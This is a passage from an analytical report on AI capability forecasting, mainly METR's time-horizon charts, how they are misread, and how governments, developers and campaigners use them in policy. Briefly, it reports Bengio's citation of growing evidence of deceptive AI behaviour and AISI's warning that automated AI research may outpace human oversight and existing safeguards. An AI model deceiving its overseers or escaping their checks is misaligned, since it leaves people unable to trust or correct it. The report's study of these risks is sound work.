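Outdated estimates also keep circulating after they are corrected. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its time-horizon estimates. Two weeks later, Thompson (2026) argued in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that a measure loses precision as it turns into a meme. The article still gave Anthropic's latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, a time horizon of more than 14 hours, the figure METR had announced in February. In early April, Lee gave the same model 12 hours, and the correction probably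 accounts for the difference.

### The same data drawn three ways

An accurate chart can give a hurried reader quite different impressions depending on its axes. For example, the five rounded horizons that Lee lists could be drawn on a chart 12 centimetres tall, with either a linear axis starting at zero or a logarithmic axis starting at GPT-3.5's 30 seconds. The last column assumes, for illustration, that every model's 80% horizon is a sixth of its 50% horizon, which is close to the ratio METR originally measured for GPT-5.

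| Model | 50% horizon | Height, linear axis | Height, logarithmic axis | Assumed 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 30 seconds | 0.01 cm | 0 cm | 5 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 0.07 cm | 3.4 cm | 40 seconds |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes | 0.7 cm | 7.2 cm | 7 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours | 3 cm | 9.7 cm | 30 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 12 cm | 12 cm | 2 hours |

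On the linear axis, the first three dots are close to zero. Two years of progress take up 7 millimetres, and the last six months take up 9 centimetres. Steady doubling looks like this whenever the chart is drawn, but a hurried reader would conclude that almost nothing happened until 2025 and that progress then suddenly sped up. On a chart drawn in August 2025 with GPT-5 at the top, the sudden rise would have seemed to start about then.

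On the logarithmic axis, the dots climb in a fairly orderly way, which the same reader might take for gradual improvement. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is the shortest of the four on the chart, although it added nine hours, three times as much as all the earlier steps together. Someone who looks at the slope instead will see that the pace roughly doubled, from about 0.18 centimetres a month between GPT-4 and o1 to 0.38 after GPT-5.

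If a model's time horizon at 80% success is always one sixth of its horizon at 50%, switching a logarithmic chart from 50% to 80% moves every dot down by the same distance and leaves the slope unchanged. If the designer then stretches the axis to fill the page again, only the labels differ from the old chart. Readers who check them will see that the best model manages two-hour tasks instead of twelve-hour ones, and may be reassured, but other readers will learn nothing new. Witkin is right that the 80% version looks much more modest, but under this assumption it shows the same trend with a delay. A factor of six is 2.6 doublings, or about ten months if the horizon doubles every four months.

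Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% charts may come from how the horizons are measured. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), errors in the human timings tend to push 80% horizons down, and to push 50% horizons up for the strongest models. One rough correction would cut the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40% but hardly changed most other models'.

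The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, but Lee found it only by moving his cursor over the dot on METR's page. On the logarithmic chart, the error bar would reach 1.4 centimetres below the dot and 2.8 above it. On the linear chart, the top of the bar would be 66 centimetres up, off the page. David Rein of METR tried to convey the uncertainty in words, writing that when METR calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it".

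### What experiments on other charts found

Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people read growth curves and forecasts, but the experiments described here used pollution, epidemics, storms and official statistics, so applying their results to AI charts is an inference. The evidence on AI charts consists of published misreadings and METR's own list of corrections, which show that the errors happen but not how common they are.

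People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend fast-growing series, such as an index of pollution, by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. They did badly with both graphs and lists of numbers, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of it helped. Suppose a minister hears that the time horizon is 12 hours and doubles every four months. After two years it would be 768 hours, but a minister who made an equally large error would guess less than 77 hours.

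A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, which seems easy to extend, but many non-specialists misread graphs drawn this way. *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences* (Romano et al., 2020) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 US residents saw the same COVID-19 death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. About 84% of the linear group correctly answered a basic question about the graph, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions, and the two groups differed in how worried they were and which policies they preferred.

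Sevi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Canada the same year and found that the scale made no difference to people's support for confinement. The two results are compatible if the scale affects people's understanding more reliably than their policy preferences. Most people living through a lockdown already had opinions about lockdowns. Fewer people have firm opinions about AI policy, so a chart might influence them more, but this is a guess that still needs testing.

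Forecasters also have to decide how to draw uncertainty, and US hurricane maps show how readers can misread it. The maps show a cone that widens with time and should contain the path of the storm's centre about two-thirds of the time. Broad and colleagues (2007), in a study of Florida's 2004 hurricane season, describe people who focused too much on the line down the middle or assumed places outside the cone were safe. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found that viewers can take the widening cone to mean that the storm itself is growing. When the maps showed many possible paths instead, viewers' judgments reflected the probabilities better, but viewers also gave too much weight to any single path that crossed the place they were asked about.

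Some experts leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given as a vague phrase instead of a numerical range. This is a reason to print "5 to 66 hours" instead of "highly uncertain". However, the experiments used facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, not forecasts, and a range whose top is thirteen times its bottom is likely to reduce trust, perhaps rightly.

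### Explainers that readers can operate

Some organisations try to show AI progress without plotting it on an axis. AI Digest makes interactive explainers because it thinks policymakers and the public must be well informed, and that reading papers is no substitute for seeing what AI models do. Its *How fast is AI improving?* (2023) lets readers choose what to test and compare the answers of four OpenAI models released between 2019 and 2023. In one example, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 all get the question wrong and GPT-4 gets it right. The explainer also shows that training costs rose from about $4,600 for GPT-2 to about $50 million for GPT-4.

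This kind of display makes improvement concrete for someone who would never study a chart. But a single question can only go from wrong to right, so progress looks sudden even if the models were getting steadily closer. That impression conflicts with the explainer's text, which says that performance usually improves predictably with time and money. The maker of the display also chooses the questions, and could just as easily pick ones the latest model still gets wrong.

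In Epoch AI's study of whether progress has accelerated, readers can lay each candidate curve over the data, then switch tabs to see how well that curve predicted results left out of the fit. Because a minister is unlikely to open the second tab, this format is better suited to a ministry analyst.

A third kind of explainer is an ordinary essay. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, tells policymakers that it hardly matters whether the best model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours, and that they should watch the slope. Kwa likewise considers the long-run slope one of the most important numbers in METR's original work, along with 2030, the year when the trend would bring models to month-long tasks. This is sound advice for interpreting a single new data point, but the slope is also uncertain because it depends heavily on the starting year. A government that has promised to act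 at a particular horizon also needs to know the horizon itself.

Visitor counts don't measure whether explainers like these improve anyone's judgment. A banner on AI Digest's explainer invited readers to take its 2025 forecasting survey, but the respondents were self-selected, so their answers can't show what the explainer taught them. To test this properly, researchers would assign people at random to an explainer, a static chart or a page of text. They would then ask what a 12-hour horizon means and how long the horizon will be in a year, and repeat the questions a month later. This test would cost far less than timing engineers on week-long tasks.

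### Design choices and what they cost

The most useful change is to write what the vertical axis means on the chart itself. Readers may take "time horizon" to mean how long a model can work alone. A fuller label would be "length of software task, in skilled-human time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time". This is long and hard to read on a phone, but it remains if someone crops out the caption. A chart of an index needs a warning that equal steps on its scale may not be equal gains in ability.

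Designers can also mark the test's upper limit. METR's page warns about values above 16 hours, but Globaia and Mollick both reported a result in that range as 17 hours, without the warning. Shading everything above 16 hours, and drawing an upward arrow instead of a dot for any model that scored in that range, would make the limit harder to leave out. The shading could begin faintly at lower values, where the test has few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task of between two and four hours because the original suite had only six of them. Some readers, however, will mistake the shaded band for a limit on AI instead of a limit on the test.

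Drawing past data and a forecast as one solid line makes the forecast look like a measurement. A visible break after the last data point, followed by a dashed line, separates the two. The chart should include the forecast, with its date and doubling time printed beside it, even though leaving it out would be more cautious. Wagenaar and Sagaria's results suggest that readers who aren't shown a forecast would make their own and place it far too low.

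A single dashed line still makes a forecast look too certain. METR's three doubling times lead to horizons for August 2028 that differ about a hundredfold, and a chart that shows all three is less misleading than one that shows only the middle one. Forecasts that let growth speed up vary even more. According to METR, a single assumption in the AI Futures Project's model, about how the difficulty of each doubling changes, can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. But each added curve makes the chart harder to read, and people will tend to pick the one that fits what they already believed. Padilla and colleagues' finding suggests that readers may also give too much attention to a curve that happens to pass through "one year of work" in an election year. Three or four curves, each labelled with its assumption, may be as many as a general reader can use.

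Drawing old forecasts over the later data would help readers judge how much to trust the new one. A single chart could show METR's original seven-month doubling line, the S-curve that flattened at around 200 minutes, and Cotra's 24-hour forecast, along with the measured horizons, which exceeded all of them. Naam does something similar with *AI 2027*. He finds that its 80% horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Such overlays are fair only to the extent that the forecasts and the data measure the same thing, and Naam compares benchmark forecasts with everyday work. The designer also chooses which old forecasts to include, and can make any group look foolish by showing only its worst ones.

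Such overlays also need a version number. When METR moved to its second task suite, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some old ones were no longer available or needed major changes to the software that ran them (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). A chart that joins old and new estimates without labelling them can show a bend caused by the change of tests. Printing the suite version and date in a corner is easy and would have let readers recognise the 14-hour figure as out of date.

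Nguyen and Fithian would also give readers a second chart, showing how the success rate on tasks of a few fixed lengths has risen from model to model. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5's fitted curve gives 71% for one-hour tasks and 43% for eight-hour ones. Most people will understand these percentages without help and will find it much harder to mistake 43% for reliability. The drawback is that each line will flatten as it nears 100%, and some people will take that to mean AI progress has stalled.

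## How governments, developers and campaigners use the forecasts

Few governments fit their own trend lines. They mostly use those in assessments that scientists write for policymakers. AI companies forecast their own models' future capabilities to plan tests and safeguards. Campaigners use trends to argue that AI development must slow down, or that there is no hurry. Many documents from these groups cite a trend, but decisions that a trend changed are much harder to find.

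### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), published in February, is the broadest official assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries. It makes no policy recommendations.

Bengio and colleagues use METR's 80% time horizon instead of the better-known 50% one. They put it at about 30 minutes and project that, if it keeps doubling every seven months, AI systems will complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. As a rough check, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025. About 7.5 doublings by the start of 2030 would raise it to 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks, so "several days" is a slightly cautious reading of the trend.

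The main text includes the important caveats. Bengio and colleagues write that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, that better reliability may require new inventions, and that METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as incomplete information. They also write that projections for fields other than software are scarce. The summaries omit some of these caveats. Their list of key developments, near the front, includes the claim that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" of about half an hour, although the agents fail one in five. The key points on 2030 give no success rate.

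A technical supplement also overstates how sharply success falls beyond the 50% horizon. It says that models with a 50% success rate on 2.5-hour tasks fall below 25% on four-hour tasks. But Bengio and colleagues also put the 80% horizon at 20 to 30 minutes, and a METR-style curve through the 50% and 80% horizons gives a success rate of about 41% at four hours. Models may have done worse than that on the few tasks of about four hours, but the fitted curve has no sudden drop.

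The projection for 2027 soon looked too slow. If time horizons doubled every seven months, GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes would grow to four hours around the middle of 2027. On Naam's reading, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached four hours in May 2026, three months after the report came out. METR had changed its task suite, and if that change lengthened 80% horizons as much as it lengthened GPT-5's 50% horizon, it would explain about four months of the difference.

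Another forecast in the report became outdated even faster. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that models would score 75% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026, so it would very likely score above 75% on the easier problems.

In July 2026 a United Nations panel of 40 experts, which Bengio co-chairs, gave a faster range. According to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, the panel found that "task complexity" was doubling every four to seven months, which could let AI systems do work that takes people days or weeks. Over four years, the slower rate multiplies task length by 116 and the faster one by 4,096. The article mentions that shortages of energy and good data might slow growth, but it gives no success rate and doesn't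 mention that the measurements come mostly from software tasks.

### Month-long tasks by 2030

The UK's AISI extended the same seven-month trend and arrived at a more dramatic result. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* says that models will be able to complete month-long tasks by 2030, with a 50% success rate. The calculation is

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

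METR originally put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2.3 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 73 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, models would reach month-long tasks 43 months after GPT-5's release, in March 2029.

The same calculation with GPT-5's 80% horizon gives August 2030. AISI's forecast of a month and the International AI Safety Report's forecast of several days therefore come from the same trend, and differ mostly because they use different success rates. A minister who read both without noticing the success rates might think the experts disagreed.

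Faster rates were already available when AISI did its work. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The table also includes two of METR's later rates. Its last column starts from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and assumes 40 hours for the working week that the model can reportedly handle.

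| Doubling time | Month-long tasks, starting from GPT-5 | Month-long tasks, starting from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (AISI's projection) | March 2029 | November 2027 |
| 135 days (Greenblatt, for 2025) | November 2027 | June 2027 |
| 3.6 months (METR's November 2026 update) | June 2027 | April 2027 |
| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | February 2027 | March 2027 |

Starting from the newer model brings AISI's date forward by 16 months, even if the doubling time stays at seven months. A government that keeps an old projection and only checks whether the growth rate has changed will miss this shift. The last column is also less certain than it looks, because METR measured Astra on different tasks and there is still no agreed meaning for a month-long horizon.

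AISI did not treat the projection as a date for human-level AI. The underlying paper, *Understanding AI Trajectories* by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, identifies eight indicators of progress towards automating most intellectual work, covering topics such as reliability, original insight and learning on the job as well as task length. In its summary, AISI also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit, and asks researchers to measure whether METR's trend holds outside software.

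AISI mostly interviewed experts who think larger language models will be enough to reach human-level AI, because it wanted to study near-term obstacles. It warns readers not to take the result as the full range of expert opinion. Quoting "month-long tasks by 2030" as the UK government's forecast leaves out both this warning and the 50%.

### From test trends to company records

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report gave ministers an eight-month doubling time for hacking tasks, which AISI's later measurements soon superseded. AISI has also produced a short-range forecast that needs no fitted curve. It found that recent open-weight models are about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. When a closed model shows a worrying hacking ability, officials can therefore expect an open-weight model to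 match it in about half a year, provided the gap doesn't change much.

On 30 November 2026, AISI published a letter from its leaders to the Prime Minister. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the leaders warned that using AI to develop AI could greatly speed up progress as early as 2027, and that they had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control stronger systems.

The figures the magazine reports from the letter come from company records, not benchmarks. In August, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work per day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

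These figures weaken the objection that tests are unlike real work. But they measure how much work agents do, and agents may do a lot of work that nobody needs. AISI acknowledged that many of the figures were the developers' own estimates. It also said that it didn't know when or by how much progress would speed up, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow it.

AISI also argues that if models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other models do the checking, and errors that those models miss could affect the next generation of models. This argument doesn't depend on the date, because the problem could arise while research is only partly automated. AISI said that within weeks it would publish draft voluntary industry standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

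### Several futures instead of one line

Bengio and colleagues base their overall picture of 2030 on four scenarios they worked on with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), rather than on METR's trend line. They consider all four plausible.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but make serious errors and need a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
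| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can operate a computer and correct some of their own errors | Discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the direction | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at intellectual work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

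Trends in time horizons are one input, along with investment, the supply of energy and data, and whether models can learn from experience after their release. Bengio and colleagues chose several futures because experts don't agree on which is most likely. They also want governments to avoid both underestimating abilities that are arriving quickly and overreacting to advances that never become useful products.

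The scenarios come without probabilities, so a finance ministry can't use them to work out how much to spend on preparing for each. The report does cite a pilot survey on one form of acceleration, in which progress that previously took six years would take two. Forecasters who specialise in AI gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%.

The lowest scenario also needs updating. It describes AI in 2030 that handles tasks of a few hours, but the best models of late 2026 can reportedly handle week-long software tasks about half the time. Those models may be unreliable enough to fit the rest of the description, and progress could still stall, but it would stall at a higher level than the scenario describes.

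The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, wrote scenarios mainly for policymakers. It started with 25 factors that could shape AI development and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether 20 countries including the US and China sign a binding safety agreement. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. CFG discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures.

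CFG gives four examples of what it excluded. For instance, it assumed that the US and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could already greatly speed up AI research. Together, the four exclusions leave 210 of the 512 combinations.

CFG says its scenarios are "not predictive". It argues that AI changes too quickly and has too many feedback loops for historical comparisons to help much, and that charts with only two axes are too simple. The number of scenarios that share an outcome is also not a reliable guide to how likely that outcome is, because of how CFG chose them. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It didn't consider these unlikely, but thought the harmful cases were more useful for planning.

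CFG uses benchmarks to define some of the yes-or-no questions in its method. One question is whether AI agents perform about as well as people on tests such as GAIA and WebArena, which involve using tools and websites. Another is whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. This format lets CFG list every combination of answers, but it hides partial progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before would probably count as a no, and the top of METR's range, 3, as a yes.

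*Beyond the AI Hype*, a separate report by the think tank CFG for European policymakers, warns that companies can tune models for benchmarks and that scores may not carry over to messier work. It still concludes that AI could transform society "within years rather than decades", citing faster technical progress, continued investment and earlier dates in expert forecasts. These reasons are not fully independent, because investors and experts both react to technical progress.

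CFG also tells policymakers to focus more on what AI does best than on its silly mistakes. This makes sense for dangers and scientific discoveries, since people can choose to use AI only where it is strong. The advice is weaker for judging whether AI can take over a whole job, because one task the AI can't do may keep a person employed.

### How developers forecast their own models

AI companies need forecasts because they can't run every safety test every week. A model may improve between rounds of tests because it is trained further or because users find better ways to prompt it. If it becomes dangerous in the meantime, the company may find out too late.

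The three leading developers treated forecasting differently in the safety frameworks they had in mid-2025. Anthropic asked staff to make informal forecasts of how much better a model might do by the next round of tests, and said it wanted to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk. OpenAI mentioned forecasting only in passing. Google DeepMind gave it no explicit role, but did set alert thresholds to warn it that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next tests, and these only work if someone has estimated how fast models improve.

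Suppose a company tests every six months and wants a warning before its models reach a 40-hour time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the company needs to set its warning threshold at about 14 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the company could set the threshold at 22 hours. But if it chose 22 hours and growth turned out to be faster, a model that tested just under the threshold could reach 62 hours by the next test.

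OpenAI has relied on forecasts more than its framework suggested. In June 2025 it announced that it expected coming models to reach its "High" risk rating for biology and that it was preparing safeguards. The next month it applied those safeguards to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without proof that the agent had reached that level. OpenAI based the forecast on its own judgment and didn't publish a trend line that others could check.

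Anthropic has done the most to measure its own trend. It estimates how much faster its models' index scores are rising than before, and Zvi reports that it put the increase at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5. It has also promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI doubles the speed of its progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it hadn't reached this point, then invited METR to check.

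Companies have better data for such forecasts than anyone else, because they see their models months before the public does. They also have commercial reasons to expect results that let them continue. Outsiders can't score an informal forecast that stays inside the company, so they can't tell whether Anthropic's forecasts have become as reliable as it hoped.

### The case for slowing down

Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped spur advocacy for a slowdown, and they name Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates. They mention this in passing and cite no speech or text in which either man explains what he learned from the chart. The chart can't have first persuaded Bengio, who in March 2023 signed an open letter calling for a pause, two years before METR published the chart.

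A trend line supports only the first step of the argument for slowing AI development, that models will become more capable. Advocates also have to show that more capable models would be dangerous, that safeguards won't be ready in time, and that slowing down would help. Bengio addresses some of this in a statement quoted by The Straits Times. He says science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, and he cites growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, which time horizons don't measure.

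METR's November report on Anthropic gave campaigners newer material. 80,000 Hours made a podcast episode about it that includes the main caveats, among them the wide range around METR's estimate. 80,000 Hours also reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, and that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure.

The episode illustrates the speed-up by comparing what Claude could do in late 2023 and late 2025 with a mathematical breakthrough a year later. Such examples help listeners, but they can't confirm that the pace of progress has doubled, because nobody can say how many years of progress a proof represents.

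Zvi writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, less than a year away, and that "we could stop the labs". He also says that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

Other reactions went well beyond what METR measured. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine calls such a short timeline an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom think such risks are a few years away.

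The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who also campaign for regulation, have become less confident in forecasting from METR's chart. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that their method based on time horizons "has huge weaknesses". They didn't know what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about whether time horizons would grow faster than exponentially.

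They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and uplift minus one doubles every six months, AI will make them twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months.

Uplift is closer than a test score to what forecasters want to predict, but it is harder to measure. If true uplift today were 1.2 instead of 1.5, every future milestone would arrive about eight months later. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speed by more than the gap between those two figures.

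### The case against urgency

Sceptics choose different measures. Gary Marcus points to reliability and to work that lasts for months, while Naam cites success rates inside OpenAI and Google. Others cite the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, or METR's finding that AI slowed developers down by 19%. Critics of METR's Anthropic report object to its omissions, and one quoted in Mother Jones said it "is missing too much" to support a forecast of runaway progress.

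Caveats also get lost when people cite evidence of slower progress. Ge and colleagues considered continued exponential growth plausible, but someone citing them as evidence of a plateau can easily leave that out. The International AI Safety Report includes the 19% result and notes that it concerned experienced programmers, but omits its wide confidence interval. METR's follow-up, which pointed to a speedup, came out the same month as that report.

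Naam's evidence is the most useful to a government, because it is recent and concerns real work. But it mainly supports later dates, and even then a law that takes two years to prepare may be worth starting now. A sceptic who opposes any preparation would need strong evidence that the delay is very long, that it keeps growing, as Naam believes, or that the dangers are small.

### Citation and influence

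Official bodies usually announce that a forecast will inform a decision before the decision is made. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) said that the findings would inform discussions at India's AI summit later that month. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report*, offered a common starting point for talks in Geneva that began five days after publication. Both documents show what the organisers intended, but evidence of influence would have to include a commitment that governments made or changed because of the forecast.

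Governments also pass forecasts on. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* repeats that AI progress could slow, level off or continue by 2030, but attaches no measure to it. The UK government cited Epoch AI's research in its discussion paper for the 2023 summit, as did the Dutch government in its policy on generative AI. These citations show that officials had come across the research, a necessary first step towards using it.

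The clearest case of a forecast changing a campaigner's plans predates METR's chart. In 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, turned from technical research to governance and public communication because it thought AI was advancing too fast for its research to succeed in time. It relied on its staff's judgment of how much time was left. It now wants governments to have the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects.

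AISI's planned standards are the closest British example of a forecast shaping policy, since the letter announcing them also warned of acceleration in 2027. But the standards are voluntary, and AISI might have wanted openness about automated research even without a forecast.

The US government has taken more forceful steps, apparently because of what models could already do rather than because of forecasts. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their hacking abilities, then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model. The White House has since adopted a framework for evaluating advanced models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026), so outsiders can't check whether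 it uses forecasts.

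## Making decisions when the forecast may be wrong

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. US officials could limit access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a forecast, because the models already existed and the government could act immediately. Most safeguards take longer, so people have to start work on them before they can measure the danger.

A science ministry deciding whether to fund a testing institute needs only a rough range, which METR's trend can provide even though its growth rate is uncertain. A regulator that wants trained inspectors in place before models can do month-long tasks needs a date, or at least the earliest date worth preparing for. A company that has promised to tighten its security once its models reach a certain level needs an accurate measurement of its current models. If it can tighten its security quickly, it doesn't need to know when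 they will reach that level.

### When to start an 18-month safeguard

Whether a safeguard will be ready in time is a matter of subtraction:

slack = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon) − lead time

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. Suppose a government wanted a safeguard in force before models reached 167 hours, or one working month, and needed 18 months to pass a law, write standards and hire inspectors. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. If the government started in March 2026, it would be ready in September 2027.

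| Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 | 8 months late |
| 131 days | 15 months | June 2027 | 3 months late |
| 196 days | 22 months | January 2028 | 4 months early |

The safeguard is late in two of three cases. Because the starting horizon of 16 hours was a lower limit, the true dates may be earlier. A starting horizon of 24 hours would make them about two to four months earlier.

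To be ready for the fastest case, the government would have had to start in July 2025, before GPT-5 was out and when no model METR had measured had reached a four-hour horizon. A government that waited for clearer evidence and started in November 2026, after METR's new measurements, would not be ready until May 2028. Even if horizons double only every seven months, they would grow from the 40 hours assumed for GPT-6 Astra to 167 hours by November 2027, six months before that.

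Shortening the lead time helps at any growth rate. The government could spend a year on the cheap, slow work, such as drafting the law and training inspectors, and leave only the last six months of work until models got close. It would then have to start that last stage when models' time horizons reached about 40 hours if they double every 89 days, 64 hours if every 131 days, or 88 hours if every 196 days. If the fastest rate is right, models have already reached the point where that stage should start.

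Measurement also takes time. METR published its new results about 11 weeks after Astra's release. If the longest time horizon doubled every 89 days, it would grow by more than 80% in that time, so a government that waits for published figures needs to set its threshold even lower.

### What it costs to be early or late

Forecasters should weight the three growth rates by how well each has predicted past results, rather than treat them as equally likely. With equal weights, adding a fourth rate to the table would cut each rate's share from a third to a quarter without any new evidence about AI. Astra's reported horizon of about a working week lies between the slowest and fastest rates' predictions from GPT-5. This favours a middle rate, although the comparison is rough because the test suite changed.

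The right date also depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that every month a safeguard sits idle costs e, and every month it is missing when needed costs l. Let p be the chance that the fastest case is true. Being ready one month sooner, in time for the fastest case, saves l with probability p and wastes e with probability 1 − p. It is worth doing if

l / e > (1 − p) / p

If the fastest case has a one-in-three chance of happening, the government should prepare for it whenever preparing too late would do more than twice as much harm as preparing too early. If the chance is only 10%, preparing too late would have to do more than nine times as much harm. Two ministers can therefore accept the same forecast and still disagree about when to start, because one is worried about hiring inspectors before there is anything to inspect and the other about a successful attack on a power grid.

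The formula assigns the same harm to every month of delay, which is often wrong. A month without a safeguard may cause no harm, or it may allow an irreversible disaster. Acting too early can also do harm beyond the salaries paid. Officials may write rules for the wrong danger or restrict useful products, and if nothing happens by the predicted date, people will be slower to believe the next warning. These risks are a good reason to begin with steps that are easy to reverse.

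### Rules tied to dates and to compute

A rule tied to a date is the easiest to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. In February 2026, the company set a target of 1 January 2027 for a method of finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The method had to match everything that participants in its bug bounty programme could find together. The company reported finishing on 6 October, almost three months early. The dates don't show whether finishing in October was early enough, which depends on how dangerous the models had become by then.

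Lawmakers have mostly set fixed thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Its developer has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶, ten times as high.

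Training compute has a big advantage over test scores because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and thresholds based on it go out of date in two ways. First, if the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a developer at the European threshold will reach the American one in 20 months, and a threshold meant for a few exceptional models will soon cover many ordinary ones. Second, better methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If efficiency triples every year, as Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's 2020 report suggests it has, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations will need only 10²⁵ about 25 months later, so a developer could build it without crossing the American threshold. Training compute also leaves out the computing power used to run a finished model, which can raise its performance considerably.

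Lawmakers expected some of this. The European Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law, and it can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if other evidence shows comparable capabilities. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception. In California, the Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

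A regulator could also set a compute threshold that adjusts automatically, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one. This would keep the rule focused on the leading developers. But it would work poorly for dangers that don't depend on how a model compares with others, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer after larger models are trained.

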